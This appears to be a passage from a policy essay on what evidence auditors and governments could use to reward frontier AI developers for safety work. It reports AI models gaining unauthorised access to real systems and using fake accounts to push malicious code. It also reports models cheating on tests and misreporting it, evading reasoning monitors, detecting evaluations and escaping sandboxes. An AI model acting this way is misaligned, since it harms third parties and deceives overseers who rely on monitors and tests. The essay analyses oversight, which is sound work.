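Payroll, invoices and contracts show whom a developer paid and for what stated purpose. An accountant can compare them with bank statements and suppliers' books, so inventing an expense is risky. Relabelling other work as safety work is harder to catch, as with the R&D credits. Interviews help a little, because an engineer whom the company lists as an alignment researcher but who spent the year on a product would have to either lie or contradict the company.

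Computing logs record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills give an independent total. For example, an auditor could use the logs to check how much of the promised computing power OpenAI's safety team received. They could add up the team's jobs in an afternoon if the logs identified them correctly. Deciding whether each job was safety research would take much longer.

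Both kinds of record suit a tax credit, which pays for effort. They would be a weak basis for a safe harbor, because a developer can spend heavily on safety research and still ignore the findings.

Legislators also use computing power to decide which models are powerful enough to need checking. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and later fine-tuning. A reward could use the same threshold to decide who may apply.

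That threshold no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, since a single model above the threshold is enough. But the bill requires a developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so the framework could leave out one of the most capable models in the world.

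Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to train an equally capable one next year, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years and to take algorithmic efficiency into account. But it allows them only to raise the threshold, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. A much lower threshold, however, would cover many models that pose little danger.

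Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably apply even this simple numerical test without the developer's logs. The FRONTIER Act also uses revenue, which audited accounts show, and spending on AI development, which an auditor would have to separate from a company's other costs. These figures are a reasonable way to choose which companies to scrutinize, though they don't show which of a company's models is dangerous.

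### Procedures and proof that staff followed them

Anyone can read a developer's published safety framework. To find out whether staff follow it, an auditor needs dated test reports, approvals, internal messages and records of decisions to release or delay a model. Staff could write some of these afterward, but a false history is harder to maintain when automated systems timestamp each entry and the auditor can interview the people involved.

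In its August report, Anthropic admits several problems of the kind an auditor would look for. The ai.rud.is post notes that a gap in the classifiers Anthropic uses to guard against chemical and biological weapons (software that screens for dangerous content) went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also admitted training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting some agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions.

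An auditor who read only the written procedures would probably have missed the classifier gap, since Anthropic's own staff missed it for most of a year. Sending prohibited requests through each route that customers use would have been a better check. This is an easy way to test whether a safeguard is switched on, but a much weaker test of whether a determined attacker could get around it.

Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself, and a programme that withdrew a reward after every such disclosure would discourage developers from reporting their lapses. An auditor could instead ask how long a fault lasted, how the company found it and what changed afterwards. Good answers could earn points in a government contract competition, where the agency can compare several developers' records. They would not be enough to justify protection from lawsuits, because a company can faithfully follow inadequate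 procedures.

### Incident records

An incident shows what a model did in conditions its developer had not planned for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

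Even a willing developer can easily miss incidents like these. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

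Automation is the only affordable way to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes each, a person would need about 770,000 hours. An AI review would cost $92,000 at an illustrative one cent per transcript. An outside auditor could rerun the search on a sample of the files, or add a few invented incidents to see whether the search finds them. Neither check would detect activity that the company never recorded.

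Developers do not hold every incident record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found another incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the task that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

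Rewarding developers for a low number of incidents would be a mistake. Anthropic's wider search could only have raised its count, so a company rewarded for a low count would have had a good reason not to do it. A safe harbor could instead require developers to search to an agreed standard and report what they find.

### Monitoring data

Developers also monitor AI agents during their work. A common method is to have one model read another's actions, and often the reasoning it writes while planning them. The resulting data can cover millions of real tasks, many more than any test.

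The value of a monitoring log depends on what the monitor catches. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their effectiveness and limits well. A log with no alerts could mean that an agent behaved well, that the monitor missed its misbehavior, or that nobody had switched the monitor on for that agent.

An auditor can estimate how often a monitor misses violations by testing it on behaviour that people have already identified. UK AISI compared the results of a monitor that looks for cheating in its own tests with examples that staff had found by hand, and still treats the resulting figures as minimum estimates. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 known violations and flags 18 in a month of real work. The true number is then probably around 20, but only if the unknown violations are as easy to spot as the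 known ones. They would be harder to spot if a model deliberately hid its actions.

The assumption is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked, across AISI's tests of unreleased models, the properties that make monitoring possible. Many were deteriorating, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's system card, the document published with a model, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

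An agency could reasonably favour a supplier that lets outsiders test its monitoring and fixes the problems they find. Paying suppliers for a low number of alerts would be unwise, because the easiest way to produce fewer alerts is to use a less sensitive monitor.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators often have to rely on monitoring records, so poor logs also weaken a developer's incident reports.

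### Test scores and evaluation awareness

Models can get good test scores in ways that the testers did not intend, so test results, which seem to be the most direct evidence of a model's safety, can be misleading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models broke the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
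|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of their test environments and probed the software that ran the test. When testers later asked the models whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. A developer might not know that its model had earned a score this way, unlike eClinicalWorks, which the government accused of programming answers into its product.

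Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is harder to deal with. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The developers report the same trend. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's system card found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell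 when they are being tested, and adds that unrealistic data or responses can reveal a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 24% of them. If a later version suspects 90%, they will see misbehaviour in only 3%. A developer paid for test scores would be rewarded because it appeared to have cut misbehaviour by almost 90%, although customers would notice no difference.

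Recent test results don't settle why newer models behave better. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may well explain most of that fall. But Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed AISI's incident. According to XenoSpectrum, they dispute whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If these two organisations can't agree, a tax inspector or procurement officer is unlikely to be able to tell whether a better score deserves a reward.

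A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested, because the model may mention that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. The 96% figure is therefore not the share of tests with misleading results. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for example by using copies of real customers' tasks. This works best for everyday errors, such as bad advice about household chemicals, because real examples are plentiful and safe to copy. A certificate or a purchasing preference could sensibly depend on test results for these errors. Catastrophic behaviour is the hardest to test this way, because a realistic opportunity to cause a catastrophe is rare and dangerous to create.

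Capability tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. To certify that a model cannot do something dangerous, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails, but new models soon succeed at tasks that earlier models failed.

### Machine-checked proofs

Machine-checked proofs are a kind of evidence that is almost impossible to fake and takes little effort to recheck. Every logical step is written so that a small, trusted program can confirm it. The auditor doesn't need to trust the proof's author, even if the author was an AI model.

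Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the strongest example so far. Anthropic worked with its partner Theorem to have Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. One proof covers a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

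A proof that a program never crashes covers every possible input, whereas a conventional test could try a million inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI has greatly reduced that work, a government could pay a bonus for each security-critical program that comes with a suitable proof, and an official could verify the claim by running a program that checks the proof.

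The official would still need an expert to determine what the proof establishes. A company could prove that its software never crashes and advertise it as secure, although a program can leak every password it holds without crashing. It could also add an unrealistic assumption, or submit a proof for a different version of the code. These tricks are visible in the proof itself, so an expert can find them without the company's cooperation if the proof and code are public.

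Nobody can yet prove that a model will behave well. The RISC-V proof was possible because programmers can define a memory error exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of deceiving a customer or helping someone build a weapon, and an answer that is harmless when given to a chemist may be dangerous when given to a criminal. A frontier model is also a huge collection of numbers set by training, with no readable instructions to check step by step. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that a tiny change to an image won't change how the network classifies it, but they can't use such facts to establish what an agent will do over a week of work.

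Proofs about the ordinary software around a model could still protect people if the model behaves badly. A developer might prove that its sandbox blocks all network traffic except to approved addresses, or that nobody can copy the model without two employees' consent. Staff would still have to install the software correctly. A proof about a sandbox would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents if staff had still connected the test to the internet by mistake. An auditor would have to check both the proof and the settings of the system in use.

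### Automated review

AI that can write proofs and search millions of transcripts might also be able to judge safety research, which would make it much cheaper to decide which projects deserve a tax credit. Anthropic's August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

So far, models judge research poorly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in 25. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test and found that newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

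If people disagree with the experts' labels nearly a quarter of the time, as estimated, a reward based on one reviewer's opinion would often go to the wrong project. Using several reviewers would reduce mistakes but cost more.

Automated review would also be easy to game. A developer could keep revising a proposal until a copy of the reviewing model approved it, and a developer that had built the model would know it especially well. An agency could keep its choice of model secret or have people recheck a random sample of decisions. For now, automated reviewers are more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. A person can read a transcript that Claude flags as suspicious and decide whether the alarm was justified, but it may take years to find out whether a model ranked two research proposals correctly.

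### Assurance levels and protected hardware

A buyer can't rely much on an audit report without knowing whether the auditor spent two weeks reading documents or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The highest level requires continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

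METR's October review would give limited assurance on any such scale, however skilled the reviewers, because it relied on a document that the developer had written. METR's embedded team can look for evidence itself, so it is less likely to miss something the developer left out. But it works on Anthropic's hardware and sees systems as Anthropic has set them up, so it could not rule out a determined effort to mislead it.

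Protected hardware would guard against some kinds of deception. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. The hardware then signs a record that ties the result to that exact model and test. The researchers built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

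This would stop a developer from submitting a specially prepared model and selling another, provided customers or inspectors could check that the model in use matched the signed record. It would also keep the test questions secret, so the developer could not train on them. But the hardware can't verify whether the questions were good or whether the model detected it was being tested.

The extra computing cost appears to be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured how much the protection slowed language models on one family of AI chips. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models. If a set of tests needed $1 million of computing, a 7% slowdown would add $70,000. That figure leaves out the engineers' time, and a frontier model that runs across many chips would be harder to protect than the models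 in the study.

Graded audits would let a government match the size of a reward to the strength of the evidence. A brief audit might be enough for a small purchasing preference, because a mistake would cost the public little. A large tax credit or broad protection from lawsuits would require a deeper audit, because a bigger reward gives a developer more reason to deceive the auditor. In the earlier example of a $30 million reward, the penalty needed to deter faking fell from $170 million to $10 million when the auditor caught half of all fakes instead of one in ten. A deeper audit that improved detection that much could be the cheaper way to keep developers honest, even if it cost several million dollars more.
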